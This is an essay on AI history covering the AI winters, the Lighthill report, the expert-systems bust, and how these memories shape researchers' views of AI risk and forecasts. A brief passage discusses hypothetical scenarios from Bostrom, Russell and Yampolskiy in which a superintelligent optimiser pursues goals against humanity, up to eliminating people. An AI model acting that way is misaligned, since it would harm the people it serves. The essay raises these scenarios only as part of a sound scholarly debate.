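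They have earned the right to say so, but the record is less one-sided than the moral suggests. Cardon and colleagues also counted citations, and by their measure connectionist work overtook symbolic work in the mid-1990s, at the start of the period remembered as barren for neural networks. Both findings can be true because the count covers every scientific field, and many engineers were using simple networks, while the snubs came from the leading conferences. The doubters also had evidence. Support-vector machines worked very well on the small datasets of the time, and the same vision researcher recalled that LeCun's ten-layer network did no better than the previous one. The experts were largely right about what they could test, but wrong about what would happen at larger scale, because deep networks needed far more data and faster chips. LeCun's early work on postcodes used 9,298 images,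 whereas the collection behind the 2012 contest supplied 1.2 million.

The story also suffers from selection bias. AI researchers tell it because neural networks came back into favor after being dismissed. Newcomers don't hear about the ideas that experts rejected and that never recovered, although there must be many more of them. The perceptron dispute shows that a consensus can be badly wrong, but not how often rejected ideas turn out to be right, so someone who holds an unpopular view cannot use it to estimate their odds of being vindicated as Hinton was.

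### One history, two judgements of risk

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun offer a natural test of how much a founding narrative shapes people's views on danger. They lived through the same years of neglect, told the story together in print, and shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work that ended that neglect. If the narrative fully determined those views, the three should agree about existential risk.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree about the risk from AI. In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. That month he and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did not sign. In June Bengio and LeCun took opposite sides in a public debate in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. In October 2024 LeCun dismissed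 such fears as nonsense in *The Wall Street Journal*. That December Hinton told the BBC that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%.

The reasons they gave were mostly about machines. LeCun argued that language models lacked the memory, planning and grasp of the physical world that a dangerous system would need, and that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Hinton had come to think that digital networks might learn better than brains, because thousands of copies can share at once what each has learned. Their jobs may also have influenced their views, since the strategy of LeCun's employer, Meta, depended on releasing its models openly, and Hinton had just left a company job.

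Three colleagues are a very small sample, so comparing them cannot show that the story had no effect on them, only that it was not enough to determine their judgement. Hinton had believed until shortly before 2023 that machines cleverer than people were thirty to fifty years away, and Bengio also became much more worried that year, after ChatGPT appeared. Their history with neural networks had not changed, so it cannot explain why they changed their minds when they did.

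The story may have made them more willing to stand against a majority, but that willingness can support almost any conclusion. A person who fears AI can say that experts once laughed at neural networks and may be just as wrong to laugh at warnings about them. LeCun can use the same past to doubt widely backed methods. In February 2023, as the industry rushed to build larger language models, he called them an off-ramp on the highway to human-level AI.

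## Did the AI winters happen as they are remembered?

In the usual history of AI, the decline of neural networks after *Perceptrons* was part of a wider collapse. AI is said to have been through two winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began in the late 1980s, both because researchers promised too much, their machines fell short, and funders lost patience. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, retold this history at an AAAI conference as a warning about the present boom in language models. In Senator's version, logic-based programs could not handle the richness of real problems, and a British report of 1973 marked the first winter. Expert systems then revived the field until they too disappointed. The most obvious lesson, Senator writes, is that AI researchers should be careful about their claims.

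Nobody seriously disputes the later AI winter, but the historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the earlier one did not happen. If Haigh is right, people who draw a lesson from two winters have evidence from only one.

### The 1984 panel

Writers usually trace the phrase "AI winter" to a panel at the AAAI's 1984 meeting in Austin, Texas. *AI Magazine* printed the discussion a year later as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). The panel considered whether expectations had risen so high that a backlash would follow. Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case in which, within five years, the Pentagon's new Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse, Japan would abandon its own grand project, every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Researchers would hurriedly rename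 their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter", a play on the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. He did not expect it to happen, "nor even a milder version of it".

The transcript differs from a common retelling, in which Roger Schank, also of Yale, and Marvin Minsky, as veterans of the 1970s, warned business leaders that enthusiasm had got out of hand. In the retelling, pessimism would spread from researchers to the press and then to funders. But Minsky was not on the panel, and he was mentioned only because the journalist Mitchell Waldrop had just appeared with him at a seminar. The listeners were mostly colleagues, and one person from a large company remarked on being "probably one of the few business people still here". Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant".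 He feared big companies, which were filling new AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. When those groups disappointed, he expected company presidents to complain to the top of the Defense Department.

Schank also worried that researchers were giving up science for products. He recalled that ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could probably do it all in ten years, and he now admitted that he hadn't.

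Other speakers were calmer. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built the most celebrated expert system of the day, said customers might misjudge what the systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how often projects would succeed, and how well the finished systems would perform. In each case, he argued, disappointed customers would become better informed and keep paying. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk", which he thought might be healthier than the glare of 1984. Ron Ohlander of DARPA (formerly ARPA) predicted a shake-out among companies but steady government funding.

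Waldrop told the researchers that the public's fears of AI were as strong as its hopes, and that some of the fears had a basis, since governments could use large databases to harass people and expert programs would put some people out of work. He argued that AI researchers should care about the effects of their machines, just as physicists were expected to care about arms control. Haigh's account of the panel quotes Drew McDermott's worst case but omits Waldrop's argument. People now remember the discussion for its warning about the field's funding.

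Nobody on the panel mentioned an earlier winter, or the British report that supposedly began it. The setbacks that did come up were narrower. Chandrasekaran mentioned machine translation, and a questioner asked about a DARPA programme on speech understanding that was severely cut in the later 1970s. Ohlander had not been at the agency then, but he had heard that officials cut speech research in favour of newer interests while "the bulk of the AI program stayed intact". He saw no chance of a repeat. The panel's silence is weak evidence, especially as the phrase "AI winter" was new and the topic was the future. Still, if these people had come through a general collapse only four years before, one would expect them to mention it in a session on the danger of collapse.

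### What went wrong in the 1970s

The case for an early winter rests mainly on two critical reports and an American law. The older report came from the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA to review machine translation. In 1966 the committee found that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people did, and American funding for the work dried up. The loss was severe for the researchers affected, but it was limited to one application of AI and came eight years before the supposed winter, in a decade that histories of that winter describe as a golden age.

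The British report was wider in scope. Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to survey the field. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the survey was meant to help the council decide on requests for AI money. Lighthill was an authority on fluid dynamics and had never worked on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), he set out to describe "how AI appears to a lay person after two months" of reading, talking and writing to specialists. His expenses came to thirty-nine days at £12.60 a day.

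Lighthill approved of using computers to automate industry and to study the brain, though he found disappointments in both. He thought little of the work that was supposed to connect them, which he identified with building robots. One of his main technical complaints was the "combinatorial explosion". A program searching for a proof or a plan has several options at each step, so the number of possible sequences multiplies as it looks further ahead. With ten options at every step, a computer ten times faster can look only one step further in the same time. Lighthill made an exception for SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that answered questions in English about a tabletop of toy blocks. He praised it highly but cautioned against generalizing from one success. His praise may have been too generous, because Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that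 the program never worked reliably.

Agar (2020) went through Lighthill's papers for *What is science for?* and found that the council had given a "preliminary steer" to this apparently independent review. Haigh goes further and writes that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. In *Brain boxes*, Bushell (2025), an archivist at the Royal Society, links the council's doubts to cost, because Edinburgh and Sussex were both asking for expensive American computers. Agar also found that Lighthill had a motive of his own, having believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. He might therefore have reached the same verdict without the steer. The steer is a good reason to stop citing the report as an outsider's neutral judgement, but it does not refute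 the point about combinatorial explosion.

Michie's department was in trouble before Lighthill wrote his report. The psychologist Richard Gregory, who had handled much of its administration, left in 1970. Those who stayed quarrelled over who should take on his duties and who could use the computers, and the university considered moving Christopher Longuet-Higgins's group out of the department altogether. When the council published the report with replies from specialists, Longuet-Higgins took Lighthill's side against Michie. Yet Michie himself had drawn a map of the field very similar to Lighthill's for the same council in the 1960s, and Agar concludes that Lighthill must have borrowed it, directly or indirectly.

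How much damage Lighthill's report did in Britain is less certain than most retellings suggest. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research dried up quickly. In a 1982 letter defending himself, Lighthill claimed that the reorganisation after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie moved to the sidelines. That autumn two other reviewers, one of whom had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Their advice fits neither account perfectly, because Edinburgh evidently still had an AI group that was worth building up but short of resources.

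Lighthill had no authority over American funding. Haigh finds it unclear how, or even whether, his report's attack on one controversial laboratory set off an international collapse, although the usual account says it prompted American funders to ask harder questions. The Mansfield Amendment, which Haigh dates to 1973 rather than 1970, affected American researchers more directly by demanding military usefulness. On either date, Congress acted because the Vietnam War had made its members uneasy about the military's power over universities, not to punish AI for broken promises. Biologists and physicists also lost grants under the same rule.

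Broken promises did play some part. Hans Moravec, a student at Stanford in the 1970s, later told the writer Daniel Crevier that researchers had trapped themselves, since nobody felt able to promise ARPA less in a new proposal than in the previous one. He recalled that people at the agency talked of teaching some of these researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing. This is one man's recollection, but it describes how broken promises could have led to cuts at well-funded laboratories, as the usual account claims.

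### Members and money

Haigh looked for evidence from outside those laboratories. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had a special interest group for AI called SIGART. In 1973 the group had 1,241 members, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, late in the supposed winter, it had about 3,500, and one ACM member in eleven belonged to it. SIGART therefore grew by about 19% a year before Lighthill's report and about 23% a year after it, while the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also counted how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in a large collection of English texts. Its use rose steadily through the 1970s, after stalling for a few years in the mid-1960s.

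Haigh argues that people remember a winter because the losses fell on a few prominent laboratories. ARPA had given MIT and Stanford, and later Carnegie Mellon, large sums without competitive review or a fixed list of expected results. Researchers at these laboratories lost that easy money, and they were also the people who gave keynote speeches, trained the next generation of professors and wrote the memoirs. Most of the growing field worked elsewhere and had never received funding on such terms.

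The explanation is plausible, and Haigh has some evidence that the elite influenced the rest of the field. He found seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, and all eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford. But Nils Nilsson, one of the best-known insiders, remembered the decade differently. He spent his career at the Stanford Research Institute and Stanford, and in 1973 he and ten other American researchers wrote to Flowers about the Lighthill report. Yet in his history of the field, Nilsson (2013) uses the chapter title *Boomtimes* for the decade from roughly 1975 to 1985. Haigh suspects that online summaries have done more than scholarly histories to establish the idea of a winter in the 1970s.

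Membership figures are better evidence of confidence than of funding. A student or a company programmer could join SIGART without holding a grant. If the total research budget had stayed level while membership rose from 1,241 to 3,500, the money per member would have fallen by almost two-thirds, and applicants would have felt the shortage even as the field grew. The figures also come from an American society, so they are weak evidence about Britain. Nilsson addresses money directly, writing that the promise of applications "sustained overall funding levels" from government and industry despite the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report, but this is a participant's summary, not a financial record. Haigh presents his counts as a first step and gives no yearly totals for spending on AI.

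This evidence suggests that Britain had an AI winter in the 1970s and that the United States, which had far more of the funding, did not. When forecasters use the two winters as a base rate for another collapse, they have so few cases that their estimate depends on which country's history they consider.

### The expert-systems bust

Haigh does accept the later winter, and he explains why in his next column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. The boom before it was based on expert systems. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and wrote down the specialist's reasoning as if-then rules. A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules to new cases. When it gave a wrong answer, the engineer traced the rules that had produced it and corrected them with the specialist's help. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built Mycin to diagnose blood infections, then took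 out the medical rules and kept the engine as a "shell" that could hold rules for other subjects.

The best advertisement for expert systems was XCON, which John McDermott designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its initial release used 480 rules to turn customers' orders into complete specifications for VAX computers. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and Senator gives a typical estimate of about $1 billion in commercial investment for 1985. Feigenbaum warned that Japan's Fifth Generation project would do to American computing what Japanese firms had done to American television makers. Governments responded by funding Strategic Computing in the United States, Alvey in Britain and ESPRIT in Europe.

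Expert systems were meant to replace scarce experts, but maintaining them required other scarce experts. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its rules and the software around them, and few companies could afford that. The systems could not learn, and they became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. Some also solved the wrong problem. Senator points out that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it saved doctors little time. The firms that sold special workstations for Lisp, the main programming language of AI, lost their market to cheaper general-purpose machines. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its self-driving land vehicle, and soon redirected its computing money towards large numerical calculations.

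The sort of evidence that counted against a winter in the 1970s supports one after the boom of the 1980s. Printed mentions of AI fell from a peak in the 1980s to less than a third of that level by 2010. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (2024) that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Grants became harder to get, which left fewer places for graduate students and young researchers.

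Haigh also points out that no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. This argument is weaker because prizes follow research too slowly to date a winter. As Haigh noted in an earlier column, AI also went nineteen years between its 1975 and 1994 awards, a period that includes the growth of the late 1970s and the boom of the 1980s.

Some of the decline was a change of name. Companies went on automating decisions with rules in the 1990s but called the result "business logic". Neural network researchers preferred the term "machine learning", and IBM had never classed its successful speech recognition work as AI. Counts of the words "artificial intelligence" and of attendance at conferences with AI in their titles leave out all of this work. Renaming does not explain the failed start-ups and lost grants. But universities kept their AI courses and,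 as far as Haigh can tell, most of their established AI staff. In South Korea, publications and funding rose throughout the late 1980s and early 1990s.

The winter was real but milder than Drew McDermott's worst case, although Haigh writes that the worst case had taken place "just as described" by the end of the decade. Of the four expert-system companies that Senator singles out, Carnegie Group and Inference survived until other firms bought them in 1998 and 1999, Teknowledge lasted into the 2000s, and Intellicorp sold its assets in 2019. Japan kept the Fifth Generation project going until 1992.

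### Rise and fall as a plot

Haigh rejects one of the winters, while Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, reject the whole idea of alternating booms and winters. They regard "rise and fall" as a storytelling device that people apply to many inventions, including 3D cinema and virtual reality. The consulting firm Gartner charts it as the "hype cycle", in which excitement about a technology peaks and then gives way to disappointment. They argue that this plot hides how promise and doubt coexisted throughout. In the early 1960s, when optimism prevailed, *New Scientist* and *Scientific American* printed attacks on AI as well as enthusiasm for it.

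They also argue that the quarrel has kept AI alive. Nobody has been able to settle whether a machine can think, so each failure restarts the argument and draws new attention to the idea. They compare AI with parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, which according to one sociologist depends on its controversies to exist. When they call the thinking machine a "myth", they mean that the belief has become pervasive, and leave open whether it is true.

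Haigh agrees with Ballatore and Natale that dividing AI's history into seasons is too tidy, and that historians have paid too much attention to a few dramatic reversals. They disagree about what happened in the 1970s. Ballatore and Natale accept that major funders cut back, especially from 1974, and write that many researchers avoided the term "AI" for a decade. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Haigh's figures. Thousands of people were joining a group with "artificial intelligence" in its name, and in 1979 they founded a national association whose name also included the term. Haigh finds that researchers abandoned the label mainly after the bust of the 1980s, so later accounts may have dated this change a decade too early.

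Haigh also disagrees with Ballatore and Natale about the late 1980s. Haigh describes an event with a date, a cause and casualties, while they see winter as a "stable and functional component" of the field's development. Haigh has the better case. Critics of AI were publishing in both 1964 and 1990, but that does not mean doubt was equally widespread in both years, and a survey of magazine articles cannot replace a count of grants and conference-goers. If controversy was constant, it cannot explain why funding rose sharply after 1983 and fell sharply a few years later.

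Their objection is stronger against the idea that each boom causes its own bust. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began with bold and disputed ideas, produced impressive prototypes, won their inventors Turing Awards and reached the market through start-ups with close ties to universities. Salesmen in those years promoted nearly all computing with talk of the future. Yet relational databases became standard in large companies, and Oracle, which sold them, grew into one of the world's most successful businesses. Sellers exaggerated the promise of both technologies, so exaggeration alone cannot explain the winter. Haigh thinks the market for expert systems failed because most customers never acquired the skills to use them well. More modest claims might have softened the disappointment, but XCON's rules would have been just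 as expensive to maintain.

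## How has the memory of AI winters affected what researchers say about risk?

Researchers take the two AI winters as a warning that AI may disappoint its funders again, whether or not both happened as people describe them. The AI safety community usually worries about nearly the opposite danger, that AI will succeed and do great harm. People call both dangers "AI risk" and easily confuse them. Greg Daco, an economist quoted in CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*, distinguished the fear that AI lacks guardrails from the fear that investors will lose their money.

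Memories of AI winters can change what researchers believe about catastrophic risk or what they are willing to say about it, even though the winters followed disappointment with weak machines and only very capable ones could threaten humanity. A researcher who remembers that forecasts of powerful machines failed may also doubt forecasts of dangerous ones, since a machine would have to be powerful to be that dangerous. Another may take the danger seriously but keep quiet to protect the field's grants. That silence does not change the researcher's own judgement of the risk, but it may change the judgements of students, who never hear anyone senior express concern.

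### Documents and interviews

In 1987 and 1988, as the market for expert systems was failing, DARPA studied neural networks, which were back in fashion. It interviewed hundreds of researchers and produced a 600-page report. Drawing on research by Jon Guice, Work (2016) writes in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* that the report was cautious about the hype around the field, and that DARPA deliberately framed it as a dispassionate case for military funding. The timing fits the idea that officials had learned from expert systems, but an agency about to spend public money on a fashionable technology has reason to sound sober whatever it remembers. The caution was also about what neural networks could deliver, not whether they might be dangerous.

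The memory of AI winters is easier to see in a 2008 editorial by James Hendler, the editor of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, who warned that another winter might arrive in the 2010s. Deep learning boomed in that decade instead.

Work interviewed twelve machine-learning researchers in the United States, Canada and Britain between June and August 2016 for a master's dissertation at University College London. Some worked in universities and others in companies. Interviewees suggested further people to interview, and Work stresses that the sample does not represent the field. Most expected the companies' hiring spree to pass and many of their colleagues to return to universities afterwards. Work describes the field's cyclical past as a spectre that is always present among researchers. Yet only one of the twelve voiced concern about hype, an older academic who had been through an earlier crash and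 wondered how to "soften the landing" of the next. According to Work's numbering of the interviewees, the same person called the hiring boom a normal cycle. Another interviewee cited a different precedent, chip manufacturing, which had once been an academic field and had simply moved into industry.

So the story was circulating, but few of the people who knew it seemed frightened by it. Work's questions were about careers and movement between universities and companies, so the interviews provide decent evidence about the fear of disappointment but almost none about the fear of harm.

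Galanos interviewed AI specialists in Britain from 2017 to 2019 and drew on 14 of 25 interviews for a chapter on promises and winters. Most of the people left out were younger, because Galanos found that those with at least twenty years in the field could better describe how hype had changed. This selection favours people who remember a winter, but their memories were still patchy. One interviewee, whom Galanos calls Matt McMeister, took a master's degree in AI in the early 1990s, in the middle of the second winter, and noticed no shortage of money. McMeister first learned of AI winters from talking to Galanos. A construction engineer said that reviewers would now reject a proposal that offered traditional machine learning without calling it AI, which is quite unlike the pressure that the winters supposedly left behind.

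### Would talk of danger bring on a winter?

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) contains the plainest statement of a link between the AI winters and silence about harm. The paper collects about 35 objections to worrying about AI risk. One of them, labelled "Keep it Quiet", holds that public discussion of the risk could cost the field its funding, invite regulation and bring on another winter. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who considers the danger grave, rejects this objection and groups it with those he attributes to bias, but he names nobody who holds it.

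He does report that a paper on deliberately malevolent AI prompted some senior researchers to contact its writers, out of concern for how such a publication might affect the development and funding of AI research. This is direct evidence that fear for funding has led researchers to discourage talk of harm. But it is a single case, told by a campaigner on one side of the argument, and nobody in it mentions an AI winter.

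A person can accept the "Keep it Quiet" argument and still think AI is very dangerous, because the argument is only about the harm that speaking could do. It depends on the assumptions that warnings frighten funders away and that losing the funding would do more harm than staying silent. The history of the winters gives little support to the first assumption. Customers gave up on expert systems because they were expensive and brittle, not because they were afraid of them. Investment also kept growing after the public warnings of 2023. That may be changing, since CBS News reported in September 2026 that warnings from researchers and industry leaders, along with calls for a slowdown, could lower technology share prices.

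Senator describes another way harm might end a boom. Competing companies could deploy systems whose risks they do not understand, causing a disaster that kills people or loses a great deal of money. Governments would then impose sweeping regulations, and funding would dry up for both research and products. If a winter is more likely to start this way, researchers who keep quiet about danger are making one more probable.

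Leading AI researchers now talk about danger, at least to interviewers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. This difference has several possible explanations. Academics may remember the winters, since university departments lost grants and students in the 1990s. Company researchers also see new systems before anyone else does, and their employers' value depends on rapid progress.

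### Mitchell's argument from overconfidence

Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) is the fullest attempt to reason from the AI winters to a view about dangerous AI. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who received her doctorate in 1990, recalls being advised to leave the term "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications. Her paper opens with failed forecasts. Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would do any human work within twenty years, and several carmakers promised self-driving cars by 2020. In her account, confident forecasts lead to investment, stalled progress leads to a winter, and this cycle was "likely to continue". To describe this pattern, she quotes the worst case Drew McDermott laid out in 1984, though he had said he did not expect it to come true.

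Mitchell blames the overconfidence on four fallacies. Researchers treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, when it may not be one. They underestimate the difficulty of things people do without effort, such as walking down a crowded pavement. They name programs and tests after human abilities, for example "reading comprehension", and then take the names literally. They also assume that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a machine could have it without a body, emotions or a social life.

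With this last fallacy, Mitchell turns from disappointment in AI to the harm it might do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines one that is told to restore carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels and decides to get rid of people. Mitchell objects that such a machine would be brilliant but lack basic common sense, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that brilliance and common sense can be separated in this way.

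Mitchell's objection does not depend on the winters, since knowing about the failed forecasts is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding it convincing. Yampolskiy lists a similar objection and replies that a system might be a very powerful optimiser without sharing humanity's goals. A machine could then understand that nobody wanted the paperclips and make them anyway. Mitchell would presumably reply that human goals and human understanding cannot be separated. Whether they can be is a question about minds that the history of AI funding cannot settle.

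Later progress has weakened the historical half of Mitchell's case. In 2021 she named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than expected. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to programs like it. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, although housekeeping robots are still rare. The advance in conversation came mostly from training larger networks on more text, without giving them bodies. Mitchell had called it a matter of debate whether more layers and data would be enough or something more fundamental was missing.

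The AI winter that Mitchell predicted has not arrived. Senator puts corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024, and Goldman Sachs, as reported by CBS News, projected $1 trillion of capital spending on AI projects worldwide for 2026. Mitchell's prediction is hard to test because she gave no date, so a crash in 2027 could still seem to prove her right. Her warning about the names of tests has held up better, and it would be good advice even if AI never stalled again.

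### Teaching the lesson

Researchers still pass on the lesson of the AI winters. Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, several of whom work in radiology or cancer research, recount the field's history in *A Brief History of AI* (2022) expressly to ask how to prevent another winter. They write that AI has "essentially fallen apart twice". They also write that the American report of 1966 and Lighthill's report of 1973 were aimed mostly at neural networks, but the American report was about machine translation.

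*NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) advises researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, on how to talk to journalists. Its section "Remembering AI Winters" follows Hendler's explanation of the 1980s bust. According to Hendler, American research funding fell in the 1970s, but the effect took five to ten years to appear because approved projects ran their course. Meanwhile, AI researchers "disowned" expert systems that were working well in industry, and cheap hardware upset the established order in research. Wilson admits that judging whether such conditions exist today is partly subjective. The paper also repeats the claim that Schank and Minsky spoke of a winter in the 1970s, which the transcript of the 1984 panel does not support.

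The advice is mild. Realistic expectations harm the field far less than a sudden collapse of interest, though Wilson grants that one careful researcher is unlikely to change public opinion. Researchers can therefore help themselves by talking about successes that people no longer notice, such as spam filters and searchable old books.

Wilson's discussion of harm is the best evidence here that researchers can learn from the winters to promise less without also learning to hide harm. A separate part of the paper covers disinformation, bias and chatbots that respond harmfully to people with mental illness, and Wilson calls open discussion of such problems obligatory. These are harms from existing systems, however, and the same researchers might be more nervous if a reporter asked about human extinction.

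It is unclear how many researchers know about the AI winters. Senator finds "minimal awareness" of earlier booms and busts in the AI community, but ten years earlier Work found that most interviewees had the field's cyclical past in mind. The field's rapid growth could explain the difference. Senator counted one paper with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title at the AAAI's 2022 conference, and 264 at the 2025 conference. Many of the people who wrote these papers have probably worked only during a boom. But neither Senator nor Work measured what researchers in general know.

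### Winters or railways?

The winter story also appears in the debate over whether AI investment is a bubble. Goldman (2025), in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, offered *Fortune*'s readers advice on surviving a "cold snap". Fenollosa (2025), in *The end of the winters*, considered the worry that a burst bubble would mean another winter and concluded that this was the wrong framing. Senator, comparing language models with expert systems, proposes three ways a boom can end, of which only the first is a winter: disillusionment, a slow deflation as people learn what the technology is good for, or an "explosion", when the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world.

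Economists and financial commentators mostly cite precedents other than the AI winters. Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, compares a possible AI bust with the dot-com crash of 2000 and the later housing crash. Gary Gensler, a former head of the American markets regulator, cited railways, electricity in the 1920s and the dot-com boom, according to Tom's Guide's *Gary Gensler warns the AI bubble is likely to burst*. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on an index that economists at Cambridge and London Business School built from 170 years of articles in *The Economist*. The index put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at 97%, compared with 94% in the period before the dot-com crash.

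The historical precedent people choose for AI affects how they judge its potential harm as well as its prospects as an investment. In the story of the AI winters, funders withdraw because the technology does not work well enough. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* instead compares the AI boom to Britain's railway mania, which collapsed in 1847, and the American fibre-optic boom, which left all but a few per cent of the new cable unused in 2001. Investors lost fortunes in both, but the railways transformed the economy and the cables now carry the internet. If AI shares collapsed, someone thinking of the winters might conclude that AI was weaker than it looked, and so less dangerous. Someone thinking of the railways would conclude that companies had built too much too soon, which is no reason to worry less about what AI can do.

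### Memory or good practice?

Much of the caution described so far can be explained without the memory of AI winters, because scientists are supposed to claim no more than they can show. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) objects to hype in AI research because systems that fall short of their promises can harm the public and worsen social biases, and because misleading claims push research in some directions at the expense of others. Its only objection that resembles fear of a winter is that hype affects how society views the field. Silence about catastrophe may also have little to do with past winters. Luke Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI after 1973. Fear could explain this, but it is equally possible that the AI systems of the time were too limited to give researchers anything to discuss.

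The two explanations lead to different predictions. A careful scientist wants as much evidence for claims that a system is safe, or that AI will never manage some task, as for a dramatic forecast. A scientist who fears a winter has a motive to hold back only statements that might threaten funding. That scientist would also express more worry in an anonymous survey than in a public talk, and the gap should widen when grants are scarce. Researchers could test for this gap by comparing the same people's private answers and public statements.

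AI can be compared with other fields that attract hype. An essay published by 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, treats hype as a permanent feature of technology marketing and science funding, and its examples include quantum computing, nanotechnology and cultured meat. If researchers in those fields are as wary of big claims as AI researchers are, the memory of AI winters probably adds little to AI researchers' caution. The comparison is less reliable now that some physicists have borrowed the metaphor and speak of a "quantum winter".

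Comparing AI's veterans with its newcomers can mislead, because the two groups may have joined the field for different reasons. In 1990, Rappa and Debackere surveyed more than 700 neural-network researchers. Those who had joined during a period of hype were more likely to say that recent successes, available funding and financial rewards had drawn them in, while those who had joined earlier were more likely to mention the field's intellectual appeal. Veterans may therefore be cautious because cautious people enter unfashionable fields, rather than because they learned caution from a crash. Distinguishing these explanations would require questioning the same researchers before and after a bust.

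## Does AI's record of failed predictions justify discounting new ones?

AI researchers have promised thinking machines since the 1950s, and every predicted date so far has passed without one. Many people conclude that new predictions deserve little weight, as do warnings that assume such machines are close. Luke Muehlhauser encountered this view while studying the risks of advanced AI for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable foundation, and decided to check the history behind it. He read several histories of the field, looked up famous forecasts in their original context, and considered what a careful person would have believed at the time (Muehlhauser, 2016).

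AI's record of failed predictions gives some reason to discount new ones. People who keep misjudging how long a task will take probably misunderstand the task, and researchers who need grants have a reason to make optimistic forecasts. But the unbroken run of failures is weaker evidence than it seems, because until somebody builds the first human-level machine, every forecast whose date has passed must be wrong. The same was true of forecasts of the first human heart transplant until Christiaan Barnard performed it in 1967. How far to discount today's forecasts depends on how many people shared the early optimism, and on whether forecasters still err in the same direction.

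### What the pioneers predicted

Some early forecasts were as bad as their reputation. Herbert Simon said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, so his central date had moved back by fifteen years.

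The most quoted forecast is Simon's, from 1960, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage describes the jobs people would keep. They included operating earth-moving equipment and doing other work in rough surroundings, solving some kinds of problems, and providing face-to-face services.

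The context helps Simon less than Muehlhauser suggests. Simon was applying the doctrine of comparative advantage, under which people specialise in the tasks where they are least inferior to machines, and so can keep jobs that machines would do better. He correctly expected people still to have work in 1980, but he also expected machines to be technically able to do all of it, and they were not.

The most extravagant quotation of the period, in which Marvin Minsky promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, may have been invented. It appeared in Brad Darrach's article about the robot Shakey in *Life* magazine in November 1970. According to histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied the quotation once it was published and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article,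 said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could travel about the Moon for months without guidance, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky later said that he had really believed in a range of four to four hundred years. The earliest evidence Muehlhauser found that Minsky held this view dates from 1981, and nobody seems to have produced the rebuttal. Minsky was certainly an optimist, and wrote in a 1967 book that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

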